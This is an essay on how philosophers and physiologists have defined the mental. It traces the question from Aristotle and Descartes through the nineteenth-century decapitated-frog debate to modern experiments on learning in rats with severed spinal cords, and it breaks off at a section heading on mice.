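# What counts as mental, and whether the boundary is found or chosen

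## What people have meant by "mental"

People generally agree that the pains, beliefs, memories and intentions of an adult human are mental. Beyond these cases, they use the word differently. Some apply it to whatever a nervous system does, some only to what a creature is aware of, and some to any learning, choice or use of information, with or without a brain. These differences matter when someone asks whether a frog, a plant or a machine is conscious, because people often begin by asking whether anything mental goes on in it.

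The reflex that pulls a foot away from a pinprick separates these uses. A signal runs up a sensory nerve to the spinal cord, then along motor nerves to the muscles that pull the leg away. This route is shorter than the route to the brain, so the leg moves before the person feels any pain. Someone who counts all nervous activity as mental will call the withdrawal mental, and someone who keeps the word for awareness will not. Neither is mistaken about what happened. They can agree about the nerves and the timing, and that the withdrawal wasn't conscious because the person felt nothing until the leg had moved, but still disagree about whether it was mental. Whether it was conscious and whether it was mental are the same question only for someone who has already decided that "mental" means "conscious".

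### Basic terms

A creature is conscious, or has experience, if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Pernu (2017), in *The Five Marks of the Mental*, calls this phenomenal consciousness and separates it from access consciousness, which is having information available for controlling action. Here, "consciousness" without qualification means phenomenal consciousness, and so does "awareness". Intentionality is being about something, as a thought can be about Florence; it has no special connection to intending. Cognition is taking in, storing and using information to guide behaviour, though how much this covers is disputed. On a broad reading it covers the pinprick, because information about the pin guides the leg's movement. A reflex is a response that runs from stimulus to movement along a fixed nervous path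 without a decision, and the withdrawal of the leg is a standard example.

The extension of a word is the set of things it truly applies to, so the two people who disagree about the leg are using "mental" with different extensions. A natural kind, such as gold, is a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. *A social mark of the mental* (Curry, 2024) gives two examples from psychology, toothache and the memory of where to find food, which people, rats and sharks all have, whatever anyone thinks about their minds. Its contrasting example is the "entrepreneurial mindset", a set of interests, values and abilities that occur together largely because ambitious people try to live up to the idea of it.

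A mark of the mental is a feature that all mental things have and only mental things have. To propose one is to define "mental", at least in the sense of fixing which things the word applies to. Lin adds in *Spinoza and the Mark of the Mental* that a mark can pick out the right things without being a "real definition", which would state what mentality consists in. An indicator is much weaker than a mark. It is an outward sign that something is mental or conscious, and it can give both false positives and false negatives. The seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, for instance, took speech to be the one sure sign of thought in another body, but he did not take thought to consist in speaking, and he held that infants think even though they cannot speak.

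### From soul to mind

The oldest account relevant to the later cases is Aristotle's account of soul in *De Anima*, written around 350 BC, which covers more than most modern uses of "mental". For Aristotle, soul is what distinguishes living bodies from lifeless ones, and a thing counts as living if it thinks, perceives, moves about, or merely feeds and grows. Plants feed and grow, so they have soul, though only its nutritive power. Animals also have sensation, at least touch, and with it pleasure, pain and desire. Human beings, and perhaps some others like them, also have thought.

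These powers form a series. Among mortal creatures, whatever can perceive can also feed itself, but not the other way round, much as a square potentially contains a triangle. Aristotle therefore thought it absurd to demand a single general definition of soul that left out what was peculiar to each form, and he recommended asking separately what the soul of a plant, an animal and a human being is. He reserved the word "mind" for the power to think and did not credit plants with minds. The standard English translation can easily mislead a modern reader on this point because it calls nutrition a "psychic power".

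Some five centuries later, the physician Galen classified the same activities in different words. In *On the Natural Faculties*, he assigned feeling and voluntary motion to soul, and growth and nutrition to "nature". He remarked that anyone who gives plants a "vegetative" soul is saying the same thing in somewhat unusual language. This is an early example of someone recognizing a verbal dispute, a disagreement that arises only because the parties use a word differently.

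Descartes decisively separated the mind from the other things "soul" had covered. His critic Pierre Gassendi protested in 1641 that he had thought he was addressing a human soul, the thing by which a man lives, feels, moves and understands, but found he was addressing only a mind. In his reply, published in *Fifth Objections (Gassendi) and Descartes's Replies* (in Jonathan Bennett's version of 2006), Descartes blamed the word "soul". He said the people who first gave it a meaning had probably not distinguished the source of nourishment and growth from the source of thinking. Later speakers noticed the difference, called the thinking element "mind", and treated it as the chief part of the soul. Descartes held that the two sources were radically different, so he regarded the mind not as a part of the soul but as "the whole thinking soul". He allowed that nobody may overturn ordinary usage,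 but thought it legitimate to correct a meaning that causes misunderstanding. He presented the change as a correction to a word, although it rested on a claim about the world, that nourishment and thought have separate sources.

In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644, in Bennett's version of 2008), Descartes still used "thought" broadly, for everything we are aware of as happening within us, including willing, imagining and sensory awareness as well as understanding. A more literal translation, which Hennig gives in *A Problem with Descartes' Definition of Thought*, adds the restriction that such a happening is thought "insofar as there is consciousness of it in us". The same event can then be partly thought and partly not. Walking is a movement of the body and so not a thought, but the awareness of walking is a thought, which a person can also have while lying still in a dream.

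Descartes attributed everything else in an animal's behaviour to mechanism. *Foundations of Human and Animal Sensory Awareness* (Brown and Key, 2023) describes how, in his treatise on man, he imagined a human body with no rational soul, a machine made of earth, and explained by its working parts how it digests, circulates blood and processes what strikes its senses. This body pulls its foot back from a fire. On Descartes's scheme, then, the leg's movement in response to the pinprick belongs to the body, and the felt pain belongs to the mind. He explained the effects of training mechanically too. He thought that a hunting dog that has learned to run towards a gunshot instead of away from it has had its mechanism rearranged and shows no thought.

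Scholars dispute whether Descartes also thought that animals feel nothing. Curry and Brown and Key attribute to him the view that animals are not conscious. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, disagrees, citing a 1649 letter to the English philosopher Henry More in which Descartes wrote that he did not deny sensation to any animal, so far as it depends on a bodily organ. Descartes also wrote of the fear, hope and joy of dogs and magpies. Cottingham concedes that this is hard to reconcile with a theory in which everything is either thinking mind or extended matter, since an animal's joy would have to be purely physiological. We can safely say that Descartes denied animals thought, in a sense that involves awareness of one's own states, and that he never made clear what feeling without such thought would be.

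By 1664, the English physician Thomas Willis had published an alternative to Descartes' boundary around the human soul, drawing the line within the nervous system instead. According to Brown and Key, he used comparative anatomy to separate the nervous circuits that produce reflexes from those that produce conscious or voluntary behaviour, and on that basis he attributed consciousness and a kind of thought to some animals.

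The third proposal came from the German philosopher Franz Brentano, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Earlier writers, including Aristotle, had made psychology the science of souls; Seron (2019) notes that Brentano made it the science of mental phenomena instead. Psychologists then no longer had to settle whether souls exist, but they needed a way to tell mental phenomena from physical ones. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano, Franz Clemens (1838–1917)* (1998) says that he wanted a positive criterion. He found one in a medieval idea with Aristotelian roots. He held that every mental phenomenon contains an object. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something. "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it," he wrote. He called this feature "intentional inexistence", using "inexistence" to mean existing in something,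 not failing to exist.

Later philosophers took from Brentano the thesis that intentionality is necessary and sufficient for being mental. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, warns that analytic philosophers of the later twentieth century often misread him. Brentano was classifying appearances, the data of consciousness, rather than things in the world, so his definition does not automatically settle whether anything a spinal cord does is mental. Whether he took the mental to be a natural kind is a further question.

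### The candidate marks

In *What is "within the mind"?*, a post on a philosophy blog, Gertler collected five features that philosophers have thought unique to the mental: there being something it is like to be in a mental state, privacy, intentionality, rationality and agency. She described the exercise as sociological and endorsed none of the five. The list below includes only the features on which the disputed cases depend, and adds learning and having a nervous system, which biologists are more likely to propose.

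- Awareness: a state is mental if and only if its owner experiences it. Descartes's "thought" comes close to this, and the contemporary philosopher Galen Strawson has defended a definition based on experience. Curry's counterexamples are integrity and intelligence, which seem to be qualities of a mind although nobody experiences them in the way one experiences an itch. Cognitive scientists also study many processes, implicit biases among them, that are not conscious.
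- Intentionality: a state is mental if and only if it is about something. Integrity makes trouble here too, since it is not about anything. Lin mentions the opposite difficulty, that paintings and books represent things without being mental. The usual reply is that a book has only derived intentionality, which it gets from the people who write and read it, while a thought has its own.
- Privileged self-knowledge: a state is mental if and only if its owner can know of it in a way that nobody else can. A commenter on Gertler's post objected that people know "from the inside" that their heart is beating or that their leg has jerked in a reflex. Gertler answered that another person, suitably wired to one's body, could in principle know of the heartbeat in the same way. The commenter suspected that similar rewiring would undo the privacy of many conscious states as well.
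- Choice or learning: a thing is mental if and only if it belongs to a creature's choosing how to act or learning how to act. Curry considers a version in terms of agency and finds it either too wide or too narrow. If everything that contributes to purposeful action counts, wheelchairs are mental. If only what the agent directly controls counts, intrusive thoughts and crippling pain are not. A toothache that nobody chose or learned raises the same problem for the version with learning.
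- Activity of a nervous system: a thing is mental if and only if a nervous system produces it. Brains also flush out their waste through cerebrospinal fluid, Curry observes, and that seems to be plumbing. Restricting the mark to signals between nerve cells removes this example but keeps the nervous control of digestion.

Some of these difficulties are more serious than a single counterexample. The reply about books needs an account of what makes a thought's aboutness its own. If the answer is that the thought is mental, then the mental has become the mark of intentionality, and intentionality can no longer define the mental. Lin makes this point when examining whether Spinoza could have used intentionality as a mark. Privileged self-knowledge has led to a more drastic conclusion. Another commenter on Gertler's post recalled that the American philosopher Richard Rorty made incorrigibility,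 the impossibility of being corrected about one's own states, the mark of the mental, then argued that nothing is incorrigible and concluded that nothing is mental.

The counterexamples are limited evidence against a proposed mark of the mental, because they show only that it clashes with what people find it natural to call mental. Curry openly describes these intuitions as thoughtful but cursory judgements by non-experts. A defender of awareness can accept the clash and reply that integrity is a standing tendency to think and act in certain ways, and that only the thoughts are, strictly speaking, mental. This reply departs from ordinary speech, and how much that matters depends on what the definition is for.

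### Pernu's five marks and the contrast with the physical

Pernu lists five "marks" of the mental: intentionality, consciousness, free will, teleology and normativity. He treats them as signs or symptoms of mentality rather than a definition of it, which makes them closer to indicators in the sense given above. He chooses them because each makes the mental hard to fit into a physical picture of the world. He finds it strange that philosophers usually discuss only the first two in this connection.

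Each of the five resists physical explanation in its own way. For intentionality, he borrows the example of a vending machine, which people describe as responding to the value of coins. It responds only to their size, shape and weight, so a good counterfeit works just as well. If brains are like that, what a thought is about seems to play no part in producing behaviour. Consciousness is subjective and qualitative, whereas physical science describes what anyone can measure. Free will seems to require that decisions make a difference to what happens, but every physical event that has a cause already appears to have a sufficient physical cause. Teleology is explanation by goals: a person takes an umbrella in order to stay dry later, while physics explains events by what came before them. Normativity concerns what is correct or reasonable. An adult may cry for a reason that others can judge good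 or bad, whereas a baby on an aeroplane cries because the change in air pressure hurts its ears.

Pernu himself suggests that teleology might be a mark of the living rather than the mental, since organisms seek food, avoid danger and grow towards a mature form. This doubt matters for plants and simple animals. Biologists since Darwin have explained much of the appearance of purpose by natural selection, but this doesn't settle whether the purposes of a mind are a special case of the same thing.

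Pernu's five marks rest on a view about the word "mental". He argues that "mental" and "physical" are "contrastive signposts", so whoever uses one tacitly refers to the other. On his view, there is no mentality over and above the features that distinguish the mental from the physical. He compares the mental to life, for which biologists cite growth, metabolism, response to stimuli and reproduction, because in both cases there is no set of features that all and only the members share. "Physical" is also hard to define. If it means what current physics describes, then the belief that everything is physical is false, because current physics is incomplete. If it means what a finished physics would describe, nobody knows what it covers.

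On this view, what counts as "mental" can change when the physical sciences do, even if the creatures concerned stay the same. To someone who knew nothing of nerves, the speed and aptness of the leg's withdrawal might have looked like the work of a mind. Once physiologists had traced the path through the spinal cord, the movement contrasted much less with ordinary mechanism, and it was much less tempting to call it mental. The contrast is less helpful where the mechanism is partly known and people still disagree about whether to call the behavior mental.

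### What each mark takes in

Four simple cases show how far the candidate marks diverge. Each entry shows whether the case counts as mental if we take the mark as a definition of "mental".

| Proposed mark | The leg's withdrawal | The pain that follows | A person's integrity | A plant's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | No | Yes | No | Only if the plant feels it |
| Intentionality | Only if carrying information about the pin is enough for aboutness | Yes, if pain represents damage to the body | No | No |
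| Privileged self-knowledge | Yes, on a loose reading, since the person feels the leg move | Yes | No; others may judge it better | No |
| Choice or learning | No | No | Yes, so far as it shapes choices | No |
| Activity of a nervous system | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far as it depends on the brain | No |

The five definitions cannot be ordered from narrow to wide. Defining the mental by awareness excludes the withdrawal of the leg but would include a creature with no nerve cells if it felt something. Defining it by nervous systems includes the withdrawal and excludes that creature, whatever it feels. Defining it by choice or learning excludes the simplest pains and includes any organism that learns, whatever it is made of and whether or not it feels anything.

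## The decapitated frog: can a reflex have a purpose?

A leg pulls away from a pin in much the same way every time, which is one reason people find it easy to regard the movement as mere mechanism. In the nineteenth century, physiologists found that a frog without a brain could do more. If they stopped it from wiping an irritant off its skin in the usual way, it often found another. Behaviour is purposive, in the sense used here, when the means change because something has blocked the usual one. Many people took purposive behaviour as a sign of consciousness, so they now had to decide whether a spinal cord could be conscious or whether a movement could have a purpose without consciousness.

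### Pflüger's experiment

The dispute began as an attack on Marshall Hall, an English physician who held that reflexes are purely mechanical and involve no soul or will. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, notes that Hall counted the wiping movements of brainless frogs as evidence for his view. The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued the opposite in *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (1853). He thought physiologists were wrong to locate sensation in the brain alone rather than in the brain and spinal cord together. He wrote that a kitten with a severed spinal cord has two "souls". The front half cries, runs, bites and scratches of its own accord. He claimed that the hind half feels, wills and moves just as voluntarily, although it does almost nothing without an external stimulus.

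Laboratory manuals repeated his best-known experiment for decades. Klein gives the usual procedure:

1. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain but not its spinal cord, hangs the frog from a hook, and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid.
2. The frog wipes the acid away, and the experimenter notes which foot it uses.
3. The experimenter washes off the acid and waits five minutes.
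4. The experimenter amputates that foot and applies acid to the thigh again. The frog typically wipes with a different foot, or rubs its thigh against some nearby surface.

Pflüger himself seems to have cut off the whole head. Later experimenters usually "pithed" the frog, which means destroying the brain with a needle.

The second wipe does not always happen. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James wrote that the frog will "often" raise the other foot, but that sometimes the stump only moves through the air. The English biologist T. H. Huxley described a version without amputation in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). The experimenter cuts the spinal cord in the middle of the back, puts acid on the frog's side and holds the leg the frog would normally use to rub the spot. After a while the frog brings its other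 leg across its body and rubs the spot with that leg.

James reports how Pflüger and his ally George Henry Lewes reasoned from these results. Suppose the irritated skin set off the right leg as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun. After the right foot was amputated, the stump would then wave and the left leg would stay still, because pulling the right trigger does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. But if the frog had moved its right leg to remove the acid, it would naturally try something else when that failed.

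This argument counts against a simple mechanism, in which each patch of skin controls one leg, but not against every mechanism. The acid is still on the skin after the stump misses it, and the continuing irritation might spread through the spinal cord until it reaches the muscles of the other leg. The delay Huxley described fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a decision.

Pflüger himself had warned against relying on purpose. Earlier defenders of a sentient spinal cord had pointed to the purposiveness of a headless animal's movements, and he thought they had sensed something true but given it the wrong name. He thought purposiveness could not prove sentience, because a process might serve an end perfectly and still involve no conscious activity. He was equally critical of opponents who had argued that a headless animal's movements cannot involve sensation because they follow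 laws, since they had not first shown that sensation does not follow laws too.

### How much of the brain was missing

Early reports often called a frog "decapitated" without specifying which parts of the brain the experimenter had destroyed. This matters because a frog that has lost only the front of its brain is no evidence about the spinal cord. From front to back, the relevant parts are the cerebral hemispheres, the optic lobes, the cerebellum and the medulla, which joins the brain to the cord. The table combines results that Klein and James report with results from Huxley's 1874 address and his earlier paper, *Has a Frog a Soul, and of What Nature Is That Soul* (1870).

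| What the experimenter removed or cut | What still controlled the hind legs | What the frog did | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral hemispheres | The rest of the brain and the cord | Swam, kept its balance on a turning hand, jumped round obstacles, escaped from under a jar | Move or feed without prompting |
| Everything in front of the medulla | Medulla and cord | Turned over when laid on its back, pushed away pincers, wiped off acid | Jump |
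| The whole brain | The cord | Wiped a leg held in an unnatural position, changed feet after an amputation | Turn over, breathe |
| Cord cut in mid-back | The lower part of the cord | Wiped its side, changed legs when someone held the first | Move its hind legs voluntarily |

The most impressive performance came from a frog that the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz put under water, beneath an inverted jar that kept it from swimming straight up to the air. The frog swam back down, came out from under the rim and rose to the surface. Klein presents this as the behaviour of an animal without a brain. According to James, however, Goltz's frogs had lost only their cerebral hemispheres, and Goltz concluded that the optic lobes and cerebellum had some intelligence. If James is right, the experiment supports the claim that purposive behaviour does not need the hemispheres, but it does not support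 Pflüger's claim about the spinal cord.

Huxley also used "see" in two ways when writing about frogs without cerebral hemispheres. In 1870 he wrote that such a frog can see. In 1874 he wrote that it sees nothing, although it jumps to one side of a book placed between it and the light when someone irritates its skin. These statements are compatible if "see" meant responding to light in 1870 and having a sensation of light in 1874.

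Two results do concern the cord. If an experimenter detaches the whole brain, draws up one of the frog's legs at a right angle to its body and puts acid on it, the other leg gradually rises into a matching position until it can rub the acid off. In 1871, William Rutherford reported that Pflüger's original experiment also works when the cut is below the medulla, which leaves no part of the brain connected to the legs. According to Klein, agreement came easily once experimenters said exactly what they had cut. By the end of the century textbooks included Rutherford's result, and nobody thought the dispute was about whether frogs really did these things.

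### Training, choice and Lewes's dilemma

The German philosopher Rudolph Lotze soon explained the frog's behavior without attributing consciousness to its spinal cord. He suggested that the frog's nervous system had learned complex movements while the brain was still there, and that it now produced them mechanically. This resembles Descartes's account of the trained hunting dog, although Lotze located the effects of training in the cord.

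The leg held at a right angle is evidence against this. Few frogs can ever have had to wipe a leg in that position, so the movement is very unlikely to have been stored. Huxley, who did not want to attribute consciousness to the cord, agreed that the frog was solving a problem it could not have met in ordinary life. But the result defeats only the version of Lotze's reply in which the frog stores a separate movement for every situation. A frog might instead have acquired or inherited a general ability to bring a foot to an irritated spot, wherever it is. Such an ability would cover new positions without requiring consciousness. These experiments did not address whether the cord can also learn something new after the operation.

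Lewes, an English critic and philosopher who also worked in physiology, tried to make any reply of this kind hard to defend. In 1858 he proposed two signs of sensation and will: spontaneity (acting from an inward impulse) and choice. He then argued that whatever outward sign his opponents picked, experiments would find it in a brainless animal. They would have to either accept the sign and admit that the brainless frog has sensation and will, or reject all such signs and lose any grounds for attributing sensation and will to an intact frog or another person.

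In one experiment, Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord halfway down the back and let the animal recover. When he irritated the front half, the frog crawled off on its forelegs, dragging its hind legs. When he irritated the hind half, the hind legs tried to crawl and the forelegs lay still. Anyone who infers from the first trial that the hind legs have lost their will should infer from the second that the forelegs have lost theirs. Lewes concluded that each segment has its own centre of volition.

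His dilemma holds only if brainless frogs pass every test that intact frogs pass, but they fail at least one. A frog without hemispheres will starve rather than feed itself, though it swallows food put in its mouth. Spontaneity therefore separates the two animals, but Lewes later stopped treating it as a sign of mind. He argued that the distinction between spontaneous and prompted action isn't sharp, since a dog that wags its tail at its master is also responding to an outside stimulus. That may be true of the dog, but there is still a large difference between a frog that feeds itself and one that starves. Opponents who rely on spontaneity still need a reason to trust it more than choice, other than that it excludes the frog they want to exclude.

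It is also unclear how much Lewes was claiming. He thought "consciousness" was a confused term and preferred "sensation" and "volition". He wrote that young rabbits, dogs and cats that had lost all the brain above the medulla cry out when someone pinches their tails, and that these cries are certainly signs of "Sensibility", though probably not of pain. If sensibility can occur without pain, it may not amount to experience, and part of his quarrel with Huxley might then be about words. Pflüger did use the German word for consciousness, but Klein finds him loose and poetic about what it meant.

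### Huxley's answer

In his 1874 Belfast address, Huxley accepted all the facts and described them in even stronger terms. He said that a whole frog with the power of reason could not act more purposively than the one with the severed cord. But he denied that purposive action shows consciousness. He went on to suggest that consciousness never moves anything, in frogs or in people. In his view, it accompanies the body's workings as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive's, without affecting the machinery, and the feeling of willing an act does not cause the act but is a sign of the brain state that does. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism.

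Huxley disagreed with the view, which he attributed to Descartes, that animals feel nothing. He thought consciousness was unlikely to have appeared suddenly in human beings, and he pointed out that other vertebrates have a less developed form of the part of the brain on which it seems to depend. He therefore considered intact animals "conscious automata", and he thought the same of people.

His argument for this was that the frog walks, hops and swims "quite as well without consciousness, and consequently without volition, as with it". This assumes that the damaged frog is unconscious, which Pflüger and Lewes denied. It also overstates the frog's abilities, since by Huxley's own account the frog never does any of these things unprompted. He could reply that the loss of brain tissue explains the loss of spontaneity, whether or not consciousness has any effect. But on his view, removing the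 hemispheres removes the consciousness and the tissue together, so the experiment cannot show which effects are due to consciousness.

Huxley relied even more heavily on the frog when he discussed a wounded French sergeant, whose doctor had published the case. The sergeant had spells of a day or so in which he walked, dressed, smoked and wrote a letter, but showed no sign of pain when pricked with pins. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man was unconscious during these spells, but said that the frog went a long way towards justifying the assumption that he was. Yet Huxley's reason for thinking the frog unconscious came from people with spinal injuries, so the sergeant's case adds no independent support.

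The most important evidence in the address comes from spinal injuries. A man whose spinal cord is severed in the middle of the back feels nothing when his feet are cut, pinched or burned. He cannot move his legs voluntarily, but they still draw up when his soles are tickled. However close to the brain the injury is, he loses only the sensations from below it. Serious damage to the front of the brain, by contrast, abolishes consciousness. Huxley concluded that consciousness very probably depends on the front of the brain alone, both in humans and in other vertebrates.

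Huxley admitted that if someone insisted that the cord below the injury is conscious but cannot communicate with the consciousness in the brain, "there is no means of driving him from his position ...". He added that the position cannot be proved either, and he invoked the legal maxim that what does not appear should be treated like what does not exist. Lewes replied in 1877 that a process can stop when an organ fails even if that organ is not its only seat. Breathing stops when the medulla is destroyed, but it also requires lungs.

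Huxley's confidence had grown since 1870, when he told the Metaphysical Society, a London discussion club, that Pflüger's position was the only logical one for anyone who believed that a frog has a soul. An experimenter could send a frog's head and trunk a hundred miles in opposite directions, and both would still act purposively on arrival. If the soul is in only one of them, purposive action does not need a soul. If it is in both, it must either be divisible or operate at points two hundred miles apart, and Huxley could not see how such a soul would differ from matter. He set aside the question of the frog's consciousness as "a totally insoluble problem". By 1874 he claimed "most complete assurance" that the frog with the severed cord was an insensible machine. The argument from human injury appears in both works, so it doesn't explain the change.

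### Levelling up and levelling down

James thought both sides were reasoning from the continuity between the spinal cord and the brain. Huxley's side began with the cord, which acts intelligently although it seems unconscious, and inferred that the brain's intelligence might be just as mechanical. Pflüger and Lewes began with the brain, whose intelligence seems to depend on consciousness, and inferred that the cord must have a lower degree of consciousness. James wrote that one can "either level up or level down", and that the two sides could go on countering each other with such arguments forever.

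Klein takes this as a verdict that no further experiment could settle the dispute, but James's target was narrower. A few pages later, James offered what he called circumstantial evidence that consciousness affects behaviour. Consciousness is most intense when an animal hesitates between courses of action and fades when an action becomes habitual, which makes sense if its function is to help with choosing. Pleasure also generally goes with what benefits an animal, and pain with what harms it. If feelings had no effects, James argued, natural selection could not have produced this match, and burning might just as well have been delightful. He admitted exceptions, such as drunkenness. This evidence doesn't rely on frog experiments or show whether a spinal cord feels anything, but it bears on whether feeling can move a body.

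James also separated the mental from the conscious more than his contemporaries did. He called the boundary of the mental "certainly vague" and thought psychology should tolerate the vagueness for the time being. His working test for whether an action is mental was whether it pursues an end by a choice of means. Iron filings fail the test because they keep pressing against a card that covers a magnet, while Romeo passes because he climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. The frog's second wipe looks mental by this test, even though James described the actions of the lower cord as unconscious so far as anyone knows. He did not say that the frog passed, and he declined to judge whether Pflüger and Lewes had drawn the right conclusion. Someone who accepts the test as a definition of "mental" can agree with Huxley about the frog's consciousness and with Pflüger that something mental happens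 in its spinal cord.

### Did a convention settle it?

By the end of the century most physiologists had sided with Huxley about the cord. Klein argues that no experiment brought this about. The results fit both the intuition that purposive behaviour indicates consciousness and the intuition that no behaviour does. In his account, physiologists came to favour the second intuition because it suited a successful research programme. Those who looked for mechanical reflexes kept finding them, and psychologists followed. In 1930 B. F. Skinner, later a leading behaviourist, wrote a doctoral thesis on extending the idea of the reflex to all behaviour.

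Klein's best illustration is a 1911 laboratory textbook by the Harvard physiologist W. B. Cannon. After explaining how to perform Pflüger's experiment, Cannon told students that "purposive movements are not necessarily intended movements", and that the frog was probably repeating movements it had developed when intact. He cited no study, and Klein comments that he was presenting a convention as an established fact. In the lecture, Klein goes further and claims that the rival positions are really stipulations about method, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. The abstract of the journal version, *The curious case of the decapitated frog* (Klein, 2018), makes only the milder claim that one research programme came to seem more fruitful on the whole.

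The milder claim is well supported, but Cannon's textbook is poor evidence for the stronger one. Lewes could have accepted that purposive movements are not necessarily intended, since Klein himself explains that nobody in the debate treated choice as more than a fallible indicator of consciousness. Cannon's remark about earlier movements is Lotze's hypothesis, qualified with "probably". That hypothesis may well be wrong, and the leg held at a right angle counts against a simple form of it, but it is not a convention, because experiments can count against it.

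Klein's own comparison also counts against the stronger claim. He likens an indicator of consciousness to a card in a library catalogue, which is a good but fallible guide to whether a book is on the shelf. A librarian may choose to rely on the catalogue for convenience, but that choice doesn't affect whether the book is there. Physiologists likewise chose to explain reflexes without consciousness, and they succeeded, but a mechanical explanation of the second wipe would succeed just as well if the cord had some experience that had no effect on its movements. Klein adds that behaviourism later declined and that a new science of consciousness began from different assumptions, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls "pre-experimental". This changed what scientists were willing to study, but it is hard to believe that it also changed what a headless frog had felt in 1853.

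Human spinal injury is the best test of whether evidence can help here. The paralysed man's report that he feels nothing in his feet is not evidence against a separate consciousness in the lower cord, because he would say the same whether or not there was one. Someone who rejects the separate consciousness has to appeal to simplicity, as Huxley in effect did with his maxim. But the injury is evidence against the idea that the cord helps to produce the person's ordinary awareness. If it did, a cut near the brain should dim or otherwise alter that awareness, but according to Huxley the man loses only the sensations from below the cut. This is a difficulty for Pflüger, at least in the human case, because he located sensation in the brain and cord together.

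The inference from the man to the frog is weaker. Huxley reported that a paralysed man's legs draw up when someone tickles his feet. He did not report that they switch to a second method when the first one fails, as the frog's legs do, and the argument had started over that ability. If a frog's spinal cord can do things without the brain that a man's cannot, then the two may also differ in whether they support experience, and the human evidence justifies less confidence about the frog than Huxley had.

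## The spinal cord that learns

In Lotze's account of the brainless frog, a spinal cord can keep habits learned before the operation but need not be able to learn new ones. The difference between keeping and learning habits became much more important in 1882, when the British naturalist George Romanes proposed learning as the test of whether an organism has a mind.

### Romanes's criterion

*Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind* reprints a passage from Romanes's book *Animal Intelligence* in which he named consciousness and choice as the distinctive features of mind. He also knew that movements can look chosen when they are not. Like Huxley, he cited the man with a severed spinal cord whose feet still draw away when someone tickles them, which he called a "non-mental operation" of the lower nerve centres. He therefore wanted an outward sign of mind that no reflex could produce,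 and he settled on learning. An organism passes his test if it makes new adjustments, or changes old ones, as a result of its own experience.

He reasoned that a reflex depends on inherited machinery that gives the same response to the same stimulus every time, and that heredity cannot have provided in advance for changes to that machinery during one individual's life. He concluded that an animal that learns must be doing more than reflex action.

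This argument has a gap, because although heredity cannot supply every new response in advance, it can supply machinery that changes in regular ways when certain things happen to it. Grau and Joynes (2005), in *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning*, remark that the mechanisms of learning are innate. An animal that learns may therefore be relying entirely on inherited machinery, and Romanes gave no separate reason to think the changes require consciousness.

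He also left it unclear whether learning was an indicator of mind or a mark of it. He mostly treated it as evidence of conscious choice, which would make it an indicator, and possibly a misleading one. But he also wrote that, objectively, a mental adjustment can only mean one that heredity has not fixed as the only possible response. On that reading, anything that learns has a mental process by definition. A severed spinal cord that learned would be a problem for him on either reading, because he had used the severed cord as an example of something non-mental.

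### Master and yoked rats

James Grau, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, has studied such cords in rats since the 1990s. His main procedure descends from G. A. Horridge's work on headless insects. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, and Grau, Huie and colleagues (2014), in *Metaplasticity and behavior*, describe it as follows:

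1. The experimenters cut each rat's spinal cord in the upper back, which severs all nervous communication between the brain and the hind legs.
2. The next day they place the rat in a tube with its hind legs hanging free, and tape a wire to one hind paw. When the leg hangs down, the tip of the wire touches a salt solution and completes a circuit, so a computer can record the leg's position.
3. One rat, the "master", receives a shock to a muscle in the lower leg whenever the wire touches the solution. The shock makes the leg flex, which lifts the wire out and ends the shock.
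4. A second rat, "yoked" to the master, receives shocks at the same moments and for the same length of time, wherever its own leg happens to be.
5. A third rat hangs in the same apparatus and receives no shocks.

Over 30 minutes, the master rats held the leg up for longer and longer. The yoked rats did not, although they received just as much shock.

Earlier researchers had reported differences between master and yoked animals, but in 1976 the psychologists Russell Church and Neil Lerner showed that a machine incapable of learning could produce the same differences. If both legs jerk up when shocked and then sink at varying speeds, the master's leg never stays in the solution long, because it gets a shock as soon as it touches the surface. The yoked leg will reach the solution first about half the time and stay there until the master's leg comes down too. The master will therefore spend less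 time in the solution, even though neither leg has learned anything.

Grau's group answered by measuring how long each flexion lasted. For each minute, they calculated

flexion duration = (60 − *t*) / (*n* + 1),

where *t* is the number of seconds the wire spent in the solution and *n* is the number of flexions. A leg that spent 10 seconds in the solution and flexed 24 times would score 2 seconds. A leg that spent 2 seconds there and flexed once would score 29. Church and Lerner's machine would bounce off the solution repeatedly, so its master leg should score no higher than its yoked one, and probably lower. The real master rats scored higher. This result depended on the strength of the shock, however. With weak shocks the response soon faded, and with very strong ones the master rats behaved just as the machine would.

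The timing of the shock mattered too. The rats did not learn when the experimenters delayed both its start and its end by 100 milliseconds. Delaying only the start also disrupted learning, but delaying only the end made no difference. Learning apparently depends on the leg's position when the shock begins, not on the relief when it stops.

To test whether training had a lasting effect, the experimenters then gave all three groups shocks that depended on leg position, after adjusting the current so that every leg flexed with equal force. The former masters learned faster than the rats that had never had a shock. The formerly yoked rats failed to learn, even though their legs flexed more often than the other rats' legs did. In later experiments, about 180 uncontrollable shocks over six minutes prevented learning for up to 48 hours, even if the shocks had gone to the tail or the other leg.

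The yoked rats show that neither the amount of shock nor the tiredness and general excitability it causes can explain what the masters did. But uncontrollable shock suppresses learning, so a master might outperform its yoked partner only because the partner was impaired. The unshocked rats rule this out, because they had no such impairment and the masters still outperformed them. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* cites several other laboratories that found the same basic difference between master and yoked rats.

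### Acquiring and recalling in mice

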